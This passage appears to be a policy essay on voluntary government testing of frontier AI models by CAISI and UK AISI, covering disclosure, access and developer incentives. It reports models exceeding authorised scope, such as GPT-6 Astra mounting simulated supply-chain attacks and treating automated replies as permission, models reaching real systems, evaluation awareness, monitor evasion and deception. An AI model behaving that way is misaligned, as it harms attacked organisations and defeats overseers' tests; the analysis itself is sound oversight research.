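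Officials can still apply pressure. In summer 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners until the administration cleared a broad launch, even though section 3(c) disclaims any power to require clearance.

The order is equally vague about who must be told of a finding. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials choose the recipients, and nondisclosure requirements apply to the access that developers give. The section doesn't require a report to Congress or the public. For ordinary software flaws, by contrast, the same order creates a clearinghouse in which government and industry confirm vulnerabilities, set priorities for repair and distribute patches. Participation is also voluntary, but the order sets up no similar process for handling dangerous capabilities in models.

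CAISI's agreements cover more hazards. NIST says their purposes include information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", and that experts from across government regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Its announcement mentions no deadline for a developer's reply and no next step if the developer disagrees with the testers.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers follow-up in more detail. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its terms. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and to give an internal team the authority to check these controls and fix problems. It is also to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the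 controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and ensures that the company remedies "any issues identified".

That last commitment is the closest these documents come to a duty to act. But it is voluntary, and the company decides what counts as a remedy. A board committee could approve a new filter when a government tester would have preferred a delay. The auditor's job is to examine the company's controls, so a CAISI finding would reach the auditor or the board only if someone at the company passed it on. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method.

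On 3 December, the White House and the companies set dates for carrying out these terms, CNA reported. The companies agreed to do three things by 31 December 2026: form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same date to review compliance. Auditors could therefore start work a month before the companies have agreed on the minimum standards to audit against. As CNA reported it, the statement set no date for the auditor's first report.

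The Accord also covers a different set of companies from CAISI's agreements. Its six signatories are Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). In June, Meta was the only major American developer without a CAISI agreement. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the Accord.

| Document | What must follow a dangerous finding | Who must hear of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
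| Executive Order 14409, section 3 | Nothing compulsory for the developer; the NSA may designate the model as covered | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" |
| CAISI agreements, as NIST describes them | "Voluntary product improvements" | The developer and the agencies taking part |
| White House Accord | The company promises to remedy the issue, under the board committee's oversight | The board committee; the quoted terms include no report to government or the public |

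Supporters of the Accord value its speed. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, called it "far better than waiting years" for an international agreement, according to Sanger (2026). Ben Buchanan, who helped write similar pledges for the Biden administration in 2023, replied that the drafters had known even then that pledges would not be enough. Sanger also reports that the companies agreed to embed outside experts who could raise the alarm. The clauses that The Western Journal quotes contain no such promise, so the promise may come from separate pledges by individual companies. The Accord itself states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

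Two bills introduced in Congress in 2024, the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House, would have established a federal testing institute by statute while keeping companies' participation voluntary. Both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Such a law would make the institute harder to abolish or rename, but it would change the response to a finding only if it also specified who must answer the testers, by when, and what the testers may publish.

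### Rules that developers set for themselves

The rule most likely to bind a developer after a dangerous finding is the developer's own policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level requires. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model GPT-6 Astra was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI judged that, with suitable tools and no human direction, Astra could find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them. The designation required stronger safeguards during development and before release.

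Under the policy, OpenAI encrypted the model's checkpoints, made internal use conditional on passing an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as intended), and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A government finding can trigger the same measures if the developer accepts it. But OpenAI judges whether a model has reached a given level and whether the safeguards suffice, and it can rewrite the policy. The framework does not give testers a way to appeal if they disagree with OpenAI's judgement.

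### What have developers done with findings?

The best-known fixes date from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of problems that CAISI and UK AISI had found. OpenAI said that CAISI had discovered two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to control the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. UK AISI also tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports.

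Anthropic credited the two institutes with finding ways around its classifiers. One technique worked so broadly that the company restructured part of its safeguards. UK AISI described the work with both companies that month as "ongoing voluntary collaborations".

These accounts show that developers do act on government findings without being ordered to. But the developers chose which cases to publish, and a company has little reason to publicise a finding it chose not to act on, so we cannot work out from the published cases what share of findings led to a fix.

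The reported fixes also had something in common that makes them weak evidence about harder cases. Each removed a flaw in a product that the company wanted to keep selling, and the ChatGPT Agent repair took a day. A simple calculation shows why cost matters. Let *H* be the total harm if something goes wrong, *d* the reduction in its probability from acting on the finding, *C* the cost of acting, and *b* the share of the harm that the developer itself would bear. Acting benefits society as a whole if

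*dH* > *C*,

but it benefits the developer only if

*bdH* > *C*.

Suppose the harm would be $10 billion and a two-month delay would cut its probability by one percentage point. The delay's expected benefit is $100 million, so society gains even if it costs the developer $30 million. But a developer that would bear only a fifth of the harm expects a benefit of $20 million, so it has a financial reason to release on time. When a fix costs almost nothing, both the developer and society benefit from it, so quick repairs are little evidence of what a developer would do if testers recommended an expensive delay.

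Developers do sometimes accept large losses to act on a dangerous finding. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped work on GPT-6.1 Astra after the model showed high levels of what the company calls deception, Sanger reports. OpenAI apparently relied on its own tests, and it had recently been through the Hugging Face breach, which must have made the harm from another incident easier to imagine. It is harder to know whether a company would do the same if a government tester's finding contradicted its own assessment, and the public record contains no clear example.

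### The findings on GPT-6 Astra

Later in September 2026, UK AISI published a finding that seemed to conflict with the developer's own assessment. It had tested GPT-6 Astra before release to see whether the model would stay within the limits of a cybersecurity exercise. AISI was concerned about supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that many programs depend on. The model faced difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where it seemed to have internet access and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated the outside world, so the model could not reach any real system. The testers switched off the cyber classifiers that OpenAI uses to block hacking.

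OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure was 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

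UK AISI published these results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI had disclosed some of the findings in the system card on the day of release, reporting that UK AISI had seen this kind of behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the testers changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500. Readers can't compare the 12% with the 29.2% without knowing whether the two figures come from different checkpoints, sets of tasks or definitions of an attack.

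Two in 500 is a low rate, but it still matters for a model that many people use. The true rate could be from about 0.1% to 1.4%, by the Wilson method described earlier. At 0.4%, a hundred independent tasks of this kind would produce at least one such attack about a third of the time. UK AISI modelled these tasks on recent incidents, and ordinary work is much less likely to provoke the behaviour.

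The more important omission was the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which did better than Astra in UK AISI's test. The system card's summary of that test gave no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, perhaps because the testers had not yet produced one. On the same day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as "better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol" and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". OpenAI's own tests supported this. In one that, like UK AISI's, used very hard hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on off-limits infrastructure 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. In simulations of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

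Both sets of results can be accurate, because a model can behave better in most situations and worse in one. UK AISI also warned that Astra might act differently when it notices signs of a simulation, and the system card reports that Astra often considered whether it was in one. But a customer who read only the developer's summary in early September would have learned that the new model was better at respecting limits without learning that it had done worse in a government test.

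OpenAI released Astra with restrictions that UK AISI's test had left out. The public version has the cyber classifiers, and OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever customers' versions of the model use tools. It also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it flags as high-risk. UK AISI accepted that the standard safeguards are designed to block the attacks it observed, but said sandboxing (confining the model to an isolated system) and monitoring might also be necessary. OpenAI admits in the system card that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to, so monitoring is a less certain protection than it would have been for the previous model.

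It is unclear how far the government's finding influenced these restrictions. OpenAI attributes them to Astra's cyber capabilities and to its experience of using the model internally. UK AISI's test may have confirmed a decision OpenAI had already made, and nothing would have stopped the company from releasing the model without acting on the result.

### Publication as a second selection

After developers select which models to submit for testing, someone selects which results to publish. This second selection can mislead the public even if every test is perfect. In the earlier example where developers held dangerous models back, testers received 800 models and flagged 64, or 8%. The table shows what a reader would conclude under three publication practices.

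| What testers publish | Results published | Share of published results that are flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 800 | 8% |
| 90% of clean results, 25% of flags | 678 | 2.4% |
| 25% of clean results, 90% of flags | 242 | 24% |

The second practice would suit a developer that controls publication, and the third would suit a tester that reports only newsworthy results. A reader who sees only the published results cannot tell which practice produced them. The remedy, as with antidepressant trials, is a complete list of the tests.

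In Britain, the most visible results lean towards the newsworthy. UK AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 includes individual reports on Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each of which described a notable advance in capability or a worrying behaviour. Between January and late November 2025, no title or summary on the list reported an evaluation of a named American model, although the institute was testing models in that period. No title or summary anywhere on the list mentions a result for a Google model, although Google says it shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute. Such results may appear in more general reports or in developers' own documents, but a reader would have to search for them.

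A developer's system card involves a different selection, because the company edits it, but it can still include material that is awkward for the company. OpenAI's card for Astra includes a caveat from Apollo Research, which had three days to test the model. Apollo found that the model often recognised that it was being evaluated, and therefore thought the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI also revised the card on 9 September to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. Still, the company chose the headline comparisons, and a tester bound by a nondisclosure agreement might be unable to correct them.

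The US government has published fewer findings, and they are mostly about Chinese models. CAISI has reported publicly on models from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. For American models, the government has mostly published only the number of evaluations. NIST's announcement of more than 40 evaluations contains no findings. The main exceptions are the joint reports with Britain on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024.

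Consent probably explains part of why the agency publishes more about Chinese models than American ones. Testers who download a model's published weights owe its developer no confidentiality, while access to an unreleased American model comes with conditions. National interest may also play a part, since American officials welcome reports that a Chinese model lags behind. A foreign buyer comparing the published results would see the weaknesses of Chinese models in detail but learn little about how American models did in the same agency's tests.

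The public also knows little about the rules for the new cyber tests. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the August 2026 framework. Its benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The rest of the framework is unclassified, but officials had still not published it by mid-October. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) adds that in August the White House did not say when companies would start using it. The framework might include terms on how developers should respond to a finding, but the public cannot hold anyone to those terms without seeing them.

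### The case for secrecy, and its limits

There are good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon would help others do the same. Publishing a safeguard's flaw before it is fixed shows attackers where to look. If the test questions were published, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, which would spoil the test. Even a bare threshold can be sensitive if it reveals what a government knows about a weapon or about its own defences.

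Most of these reasons concern details or timing. UK AISI's Astra report gave attack rates, described the behaviour in general terms and named the safeguards that were off, without supplying a working attack. Similarly, computer security researchers customarily tell the maker of faulty software in private and publish after the maker has had time to repair it. When UK AISI's own tests led models to act against real people and organisations in July 2026, it notified GitHub, the software platform involved, before publishing. It worked with GitHub to remove what the models had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted. It also planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit evaluator.

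Secrecy has a drawback when outsiders could use a finding to protect themselves. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted attack route. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

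The test had important limits, listed in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026): the models' safeguards were off, no security team was responding to the attack, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, advised organisations alongside the result to take outdated systems offline and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

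Network managers across the country had the most to do after this finding, but they had no part in the agreement between UK AISI and OpenAI. They learned of the finding about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that the Prime Minister had received the findings before publication. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards, with an additional security review for wider access. Those safeguards make an attack with this model less likely, but network managers also have to prepare for other models with similar abilities and weaker restrictions.

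Earlier publication might not have been possible. The Zero Energy network took five months to build, so AISI may not have had it ready when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and careful analysis takes time. But a government that had a reliable result before release could warn defenders in general terms without naming the model or describing the attack. Attackers would learn little from a warning such as "assume that an attacker can now work through a well-protected small network without human help" that they wouldn't learn from the next product launch.

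The public register of submitted models described earlier could also state the hazard tested, whether the testers had raised a serious concern and whether the developer had responded. The strongest objection is that a flag for biological weapons would tell a would-be attacker which model to choose. To avoid this, testers could delay that entry until the developer had fixed the problem or withdrawn the model, or until a fixed deadline if that came first. This would not work for a model whose weights were already public, because nobody can withdraw the copies. Officials would have to decide case by case whether the warning to defenders outweighed the help to attackers.

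## What does access by consent give a government tester, and what does it cost?

Testers who publish more findings, and publish them sooner, could lose some of the developer goodwill that gets them access. Defenders of voluntary testing argue that this goodwill is worth protecting because it brings deeper access, builds expertise, makes developers more candid and lets both sides move quickly. A law could also provide some of these benefits, and a tester that relies on goodwill can lose its access or its independence.

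### What developers have handed over

The most detailed accounts of access come from the two developers that have worked with both institutes longest. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave testers models ranging from unprotected versions to ones with full safeguards, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. Anthropic also shared the design of its safeguards, the vulnerabilities it knew of and its detailed rules on prohibited requests. Testers could see its classifiers' scores, which presumably helped them tell whether a failed attack had come close to working. At critical times the teams were in daily contact.

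UK AISI had similar access for its tests of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). UK AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor models, and OpenAI switched off selected safeguards and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. The teams met about once a week from May 2025 until GPT-5's release in August. UK AISI would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the testing would start again. OpenAI also built custom configurations in response to the testers' results.

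The UK AI Security Institute agrees that the special access helped, and in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* it credits both companies with providing "non-public tooling and safeguard details". But all three organisations had an interest in presenting the work as a success, and none compared the results with what the same testers would have found without that access.

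CAISI's experts found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. They then combined the vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the full sequence worked about half the time. Early access had helped the experts understand the system, but they red-teamed the version already on sale, so skilled outsiders might have found the same flaws, though more slowly.

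Access has also been limited. Charnock and colleagues call access "black-box" if evaluators can only query a model and read its output, even when the model has no safeguards. With "white-box" access, evaluators could also examine the model's internal activity and retrain it. Neither company mentions giving governments white-box access in its 2025 account. UK AISI's researchers also receive no information about how developers train the leading models, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Without it, they would struggle to check whether a developer had trained a model on tasks resembling their tests.

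### Which of these could a legal order obtain?

A legal order works best for obtaining things that already exist, and less well for work that depends on initiative, such as an engineer noticing that the testers have set up a model badly. The table compares access by consent with access by legal order, but does not consider whether existing law would support such an order.

| Kind of access | What consent has provided | What an order could add or lose |
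| --- | --- | --- |
| Models without safeguards | Unprotected versions from Anthropic and OpenAI | Could demand an existing version; would need to specify the work if the developer had to create one |
| Internal documents | Known vulnerabilities, safeguard designs, content rules | Could demand them, though the developer might read the request narrowly |
| Engineers' help | Frequent meetings and custom configurations | Could require answers, but hardly enthusiasm |
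| Classified testing | Allowed under CAISI's agreements | Could require the model; the government would still supply the setting and cleared staff |
| Training information and model internals | Not mentioned in the two companies' accounts | Could demand what developers have been reluctant to share |

Consent therefore works most clearly better than a legal order for getting engineers' help, and most clearly worse for getting training information and model internals. A company legally required to supply its model may still send its best engineers to the meetings, because it wants the testers to find flaws before criminals do. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has ever had the power to compel access, so their records cannot show whether such a power would make engineers less helpful.

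Developers have reasons to limit what they share. Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed data about a model's outputs can reveal its size and architecture, and that evaluators who work with several companies could accidentally pass knowledge from one to another. Nondisclosure agreements, temporary accounts and supervised document rooms reduce these risks, and would also do so if access were compelled. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits of expanded access may outweigh its drawbacks, because companies often accept outside assessments that no law requires. That shows companies find the access they already give worthwhile, but it is weak evidence about the access they withhold.

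### Does early access build expertise?

A government that waited for settled rules before testing might wait a long time. Hersey (2025), in *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*, reported that Oliver Ilott, then director of UK AISI, told a standards summit in March 2025 not to expect mature standards while developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive technology. Voluntary testing let the institute start learning in November 2023. Its director, Beaumont (2025), reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025.

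The UK AI Security Institute's published work is good evidence that it has learned from testing models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests. UK AISI found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 9% of the time in late 2023 and 50% of the time two years later. In 2025 it tested the first model able to complete tasks meant for experts with more than ten years' experience. Models have since gone well beyond this, but a tester that has followed their progress for years is better placed to recognise an unusual jump.

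The institute has also developed methods that others can use. Beaumont lists a benchmark for early signs of self-replication, experiments on detecting sandbagging, and statistical techniques for judging how reliable evaluators are. Governments, companies and academics use the institute's open software for running evaluations, Inspect.

It is less clear how much of this depended on access to unreleased models. Beaumont's total of 30 does not separate unreleased models from those already on the market. The institute's study of AI persuasion, with more than 76,000 participants, could probably have used commercial models. But the repeated tests of safeguard prototypes required developers' help, and the institute ran its large study of data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) with Anthropic.

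Money and recruitment matter as well. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The New York Times reported that its staff, apart from senior leaders, earn at most £145,000, and that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. CEPA, a policy institute, argues that hiring from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories helped UK AISI win companies' trust. If so, expertise led to access as well as resulting from it. A law compelling access would achieve little unless the government also hired people able to use that access.

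CAISI's expertise is harder for outsiders to judge. It has published assessments of Chinese models but revealed little about how it evaluates language models, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Its leadership has also been less stable, and a tester can lose unwritten knowledge when experienced people leave.

### Are developers more candid when nobody punishes them?

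Ilott said that developers submitted their models because they wanted to hear about problems. Xander Davies, who leads a red team at UK AISI, told The New York Times that after the institute reports a problem, companies try to fix it and "actually strengthen their system with us". Anthropic's decision to hand over a record of known vulnerabilities is more persuasive than either statement, because the testers might not have found all of them on their own.

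The argument is that a developer will volunteer more if doing so brings no penalty. Suppose it knows of a weakness. If it tells the testers, it gets help worth *B* but expects a penalty *K*, such as a delayed release. If it stays silent, the testers find the weakness anyway with probability *r*. It then gets the same help and the same penalty, plus an extra penalty *M* for hiding the problem. Telling them is worth *B* − *K*, and silence is worth *r*(*B* − *K* − *M*), so the developer does better to tell them if

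*K* < *B* + *rM*/(1 − *r*).

If *B* is 3, *r* is 20% and there is no penalty for concealment, the developer speaks up only if the penalty for doing so is below 3. If the penalty for concealment is 20, that limit rises to 8. If better testers also raise *r* to 50%, it rises to 23.

In this model, candour depends on the penalties and the testers' skill, but not on consent. A law could protect developers that report problems and punish those that hide them, an approach related to the protections in aviation reporting. A voluntary scheme can offer the protection, but it has few ways to punish concealment beyond bad publicity.

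American developers also cannot be sure that the government won't penalize them for what they disclose. In June 2026, the government blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos for nearly three weeks on national security grounds, NDTV reported. Commerce Secretary Lutnick lifted the restrictions after saying that the company had addressed the government's concerns. NDTV's report does not link the block to anything Anthropic had told CAISI, but other developers could reasonably conclude that officials who learn of a dangerous capability may stop a company from selling its model.

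### Speed and the reputational argument

Under a voluntary agreement, a developer and a government tester can start quickly and change what they test without legislation. In July 2025 OpenAI and CAISI extended their work from model capabilities to agent security. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days later. A statute that listed specific tests might have needed amending before either project could begin.

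Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, want to use this flexibility to prepare the country for dangerous models. Dean Ball is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Kevin Frazier directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas. They suggest that developers let CAISI test models with materially new capabilities two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious cyber threat, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which could use an existing fund to help governments and businesses find and fix their security weaknesses.

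To use the fund in advance, CISA's director would have to determine that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a model with heightened cyber capabilities would probably qualify. I think this is the weakest step in their plan, because a model that makes many kinds of attack easier does not obviously amount to one specific incident.

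Ball and Frazier argue that developers would agree to testing to protect their reputations. A company would not want to read the headline "AI Lab Bypasses Federal Testing; Cyberattacks Proliferate", or to see its new model blamed for interfering with an election days after release. Ball and Frazier add that developers should prefer a short voluntary test because it is the arrangement most likely to prevent a compulsory one.

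Reputational pressure helps explain why well-known developers sign agreements. It gives them less reason to allow testers deep access, since a company could avoid bad headlines by submitting a heavily restricted version for a few days. The pressure also depends on the public finding out who skipped the test. And it can be slow to work; Meta still had no agreement in late June 2026.

Ball and Frazier recognise that cooperation carries risks for developers too. They warn that unless CISA protects information about models as carefully as it protects vulnerability reports from private researchers, developers might conclude that cooperation "invites leakage rather than partnership".

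Flexibility also makes access easy to withdraw. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, described developers' decisions about access as often ad hoc and opaque. They proposed that each developer publish, in advance, its conditions for granting or revoking particular kinds of access for particular groups, including government institutes. Access would still be voluntary, but a developer that withdrew it after an embarrassing finding would have to break or rewrite a public rule, which would probably be harder than declining a private request.

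### Does dependence make testers softer?

A tester that can lose access has a reason to be lenient. Suppose that publishing a harsh finding would raise the chance of a developer withdrawing access from 2% to 10%. Officials would have to weigh the value of publishing against an additional 8-percentage-point chance of losing all future tests of that company's models, and no other company could provide access to them. Even if the developer made no threat, officials might ask easier questions or choose milder words, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

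This is an inference from incentives, and there is little evidence that it has happened. No developer is known to have got CAISI or UK AISI to soften a finding by threatening to end access. OpenAI let UK AISI test a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra even after the institute published unflattering results for GPT-6 Astra, which is some evidence against the inference. The New York Times also reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

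The same newspaper reports that UK AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Deference to developers could be part of the reason, but so could national security, and the secrecy would look the same to outsiders in either case.

The best-documented restriction on publication came from the government itself. In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials also told CAISI to remove its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The story relies on unnamed sources. Some assessments still came out, including the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. But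 by November the centre had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

OpenAI did not support weakening CAISI. It discussed with officials the importance of preserving the centre's power, and has argued publicly that a stronger CAISI should help the federal government lead the testing of the most advanced systems. This support does not settle whether CAISI is tough enough. OpenAI may value a competent tester, but it may also prefer a civilian body it knows to security agencies that might delay its releases, or one national regime to a collection of state laws.

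Testers can also have personal ties to the companies they assess. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. The sale probably cost him a great deal, because Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, when The New York Times interviewed him in May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion. Selling removed his direct financial interest, but an official's friendships at a former employer, or hopes of a later job there, are harder to deal with.

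Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial relationships for private auditors, and cooling-off periods for people moving between companies and auditors in either direction. Long cooling-off periods would leave government institutes with fewer people to hire, because many of the people best able to test advanced models have recently worked on them. An institute that cannot match company salaries would have even fewer candidates.

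### A director removed after four days

Ties to a developer can also make a tester politically vulnerable. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became director of CAISI. He had moved across the country and given up Anthropic equity to take the job, but was out after four days. According to Tom's Hardware, the Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* says the Post also reported that the White House acted after realising he had worked at Anthropic.

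The administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time. In March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. Some officials told the Wall Street Journal that Burns was removed because of this dispute. If they are right, the head of the testing body lost his job for reasons unrelated to the quality of its tests. His past employment at Anthropic could have been a good reason to keep him from judging its models, since he might still have favoured his old colleagues after giving up his equity.

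His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months later, and the administration did not say why. That July the White House also launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of cyber vulnerabilities across federal agencies. The Commerce Department took part, but CAISI was not on the list of participants. A testing body with experienced staff and good relations with developers can still lose influence if senior officials prefer another agency.

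### Agreements that changed with the administration

The renegotiation of CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also shows that such agreements depend on politics. In 2024, NIST presented the original agreements as a way to advance safe and trustworthy AI, building on the Biden administration's work. It planned to work closely with the British institute to give the companies feedback on safety improvements. When NIST described the renegotiated agreements in May 2026, it gave more prominence to national security and international competition.

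NIST attributes the change to the government's priorities, but new negotiations also gave the companies a chance to ask for different terms. The agreements remain unpublished, so the public cannot tell whether the testers gained or lost access. Anthropic's agreement stayed in place while two lawsuits arising from the company's dispute with the government were unresolved, so technical cooperation can apparently continue through a serious political conflict.

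### When Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests

Anthropic's pause in July 2026 is the clearest case of a developer interrupting access. Anthropic reported that it began reviewing transcripts of earlier evaluations on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. The earliest incidents dated to April. The models had been running without the usual classifiers and monitoring, and a mistake in an outside evaluator's set-up had left them connected to the internet.

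Anthropic gave a specific safety reason for the pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), acknowledging that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its internal cyber evaluations briefly and external ones on pre-release models for longer. The external tests had resumed by 31 August, so the interruption lasted at most 39 days. The safety explanation is credible because the models had broken into real systems and Anthropic had also stopped its own tests.

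The episode still shows that the developer controls access, since Anthropic decided when outside tests would stop, when they could restart and on what conditions. It asked every organisation that tests pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Under these practices, evaluators should normally isolate the model from the internet and verify this before each evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape, under close supervision, and confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when a task is impossible. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

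These precautions are sensible, but one could change what a test measures. Anthropic wants every prompt to state what the model may and may not do, and to phrase the limits as instructions. GPT-6 Astra carried out far fewer simulated attacks when UK AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly. A tester that always gives clear instructions would learn less about how a model behaves when a careless customer gives vague ones. Testers could study that safely in a full simulation, but they might need Anthropic's agreement, because its conditions apply to all cyber-related evaluations that partners run with their own tools.

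A government with legal powers would face the same danger of models escaping and should also stop unsafe tests. But it could consult the developer and then set its own conditions for restarting them.

### Why cooperation lasts, and when it ends

Developers and testers deal with each other repeatedly, which can sustain cooperation without a legal duty. A company that refuses a test today may lose expert help with its next model, attract bad publicity or strengthen the case for regulation. Let *g* be what it saves by refusing now and *v* the value of a good relationship at each later release. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to each release compared with the one before. If one refusal would end the relationship for good, the company does better to cooperate when

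*g* < *δv*/(1 − *δ*).

Suppose refusing saves $30 million, the relationship is worth $5 million per release and *δ* is 0.9. The future relationship is then worth $45 million, so the company cooperates. The table shows how this can change.

| What changes | Value of the future relationship | Gain from refusing or ignoring the testers | Does the company cooperate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $45 million | $30 million | Yes |
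| The threat of regulation fades, and *v* falls to $3 million | $27 million | $30 million | No |
| A finding would require an expensive delay | $45 million | $60 million | No |
| The company doubts that the testing body will last, and *δ* falls to 0.8 | $20 million | $30 million | No |

The last row connects political and commercial dependence. When an administration dismisses directors or sidelines its testing body, developers have less reason to put effort into a relationship with it, even if they think well of its staff.

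Testers also have less power in practice than in the model, where a company's refusal ends the relationship. A tester wants access to the next AI model, and would probably accept it from a company that had refused before. Most of the pressure on companies therefore has to come from legislators, customers and the press.

The events of 2026 are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Google, Microsoft and xAI announced their agreements one day after reports that the administration was considering compulsory pre-release review of models. The companies must have started negotiating before those reports, though they may already have expected tougher rules. President Trump's June order then disclaimed compulsory licensing, yet testing continued. The summer's AI break-ins may have made the companies more afraid of public blame, and that fear may have replaced the threat of regulation as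 their reason to cooperate.

Private evaluators could weaken a government tester's position. The Associated Press noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms, and that the companies can limit these firms' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role government testing plays if companies also set up their own evaluation systems or hire outsiders. A developer with a respected private evaluator has less to lose by refusing government testing, except where the tests need classified knowledge.

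### What would show that trust had improved disclosure?

Showing that trust makes developers more candid would require evidence that, as trust grows, they tell testers about a larger share of the problems they know of. A growing number of agreements or a longer list of repaired flaws would not show this.

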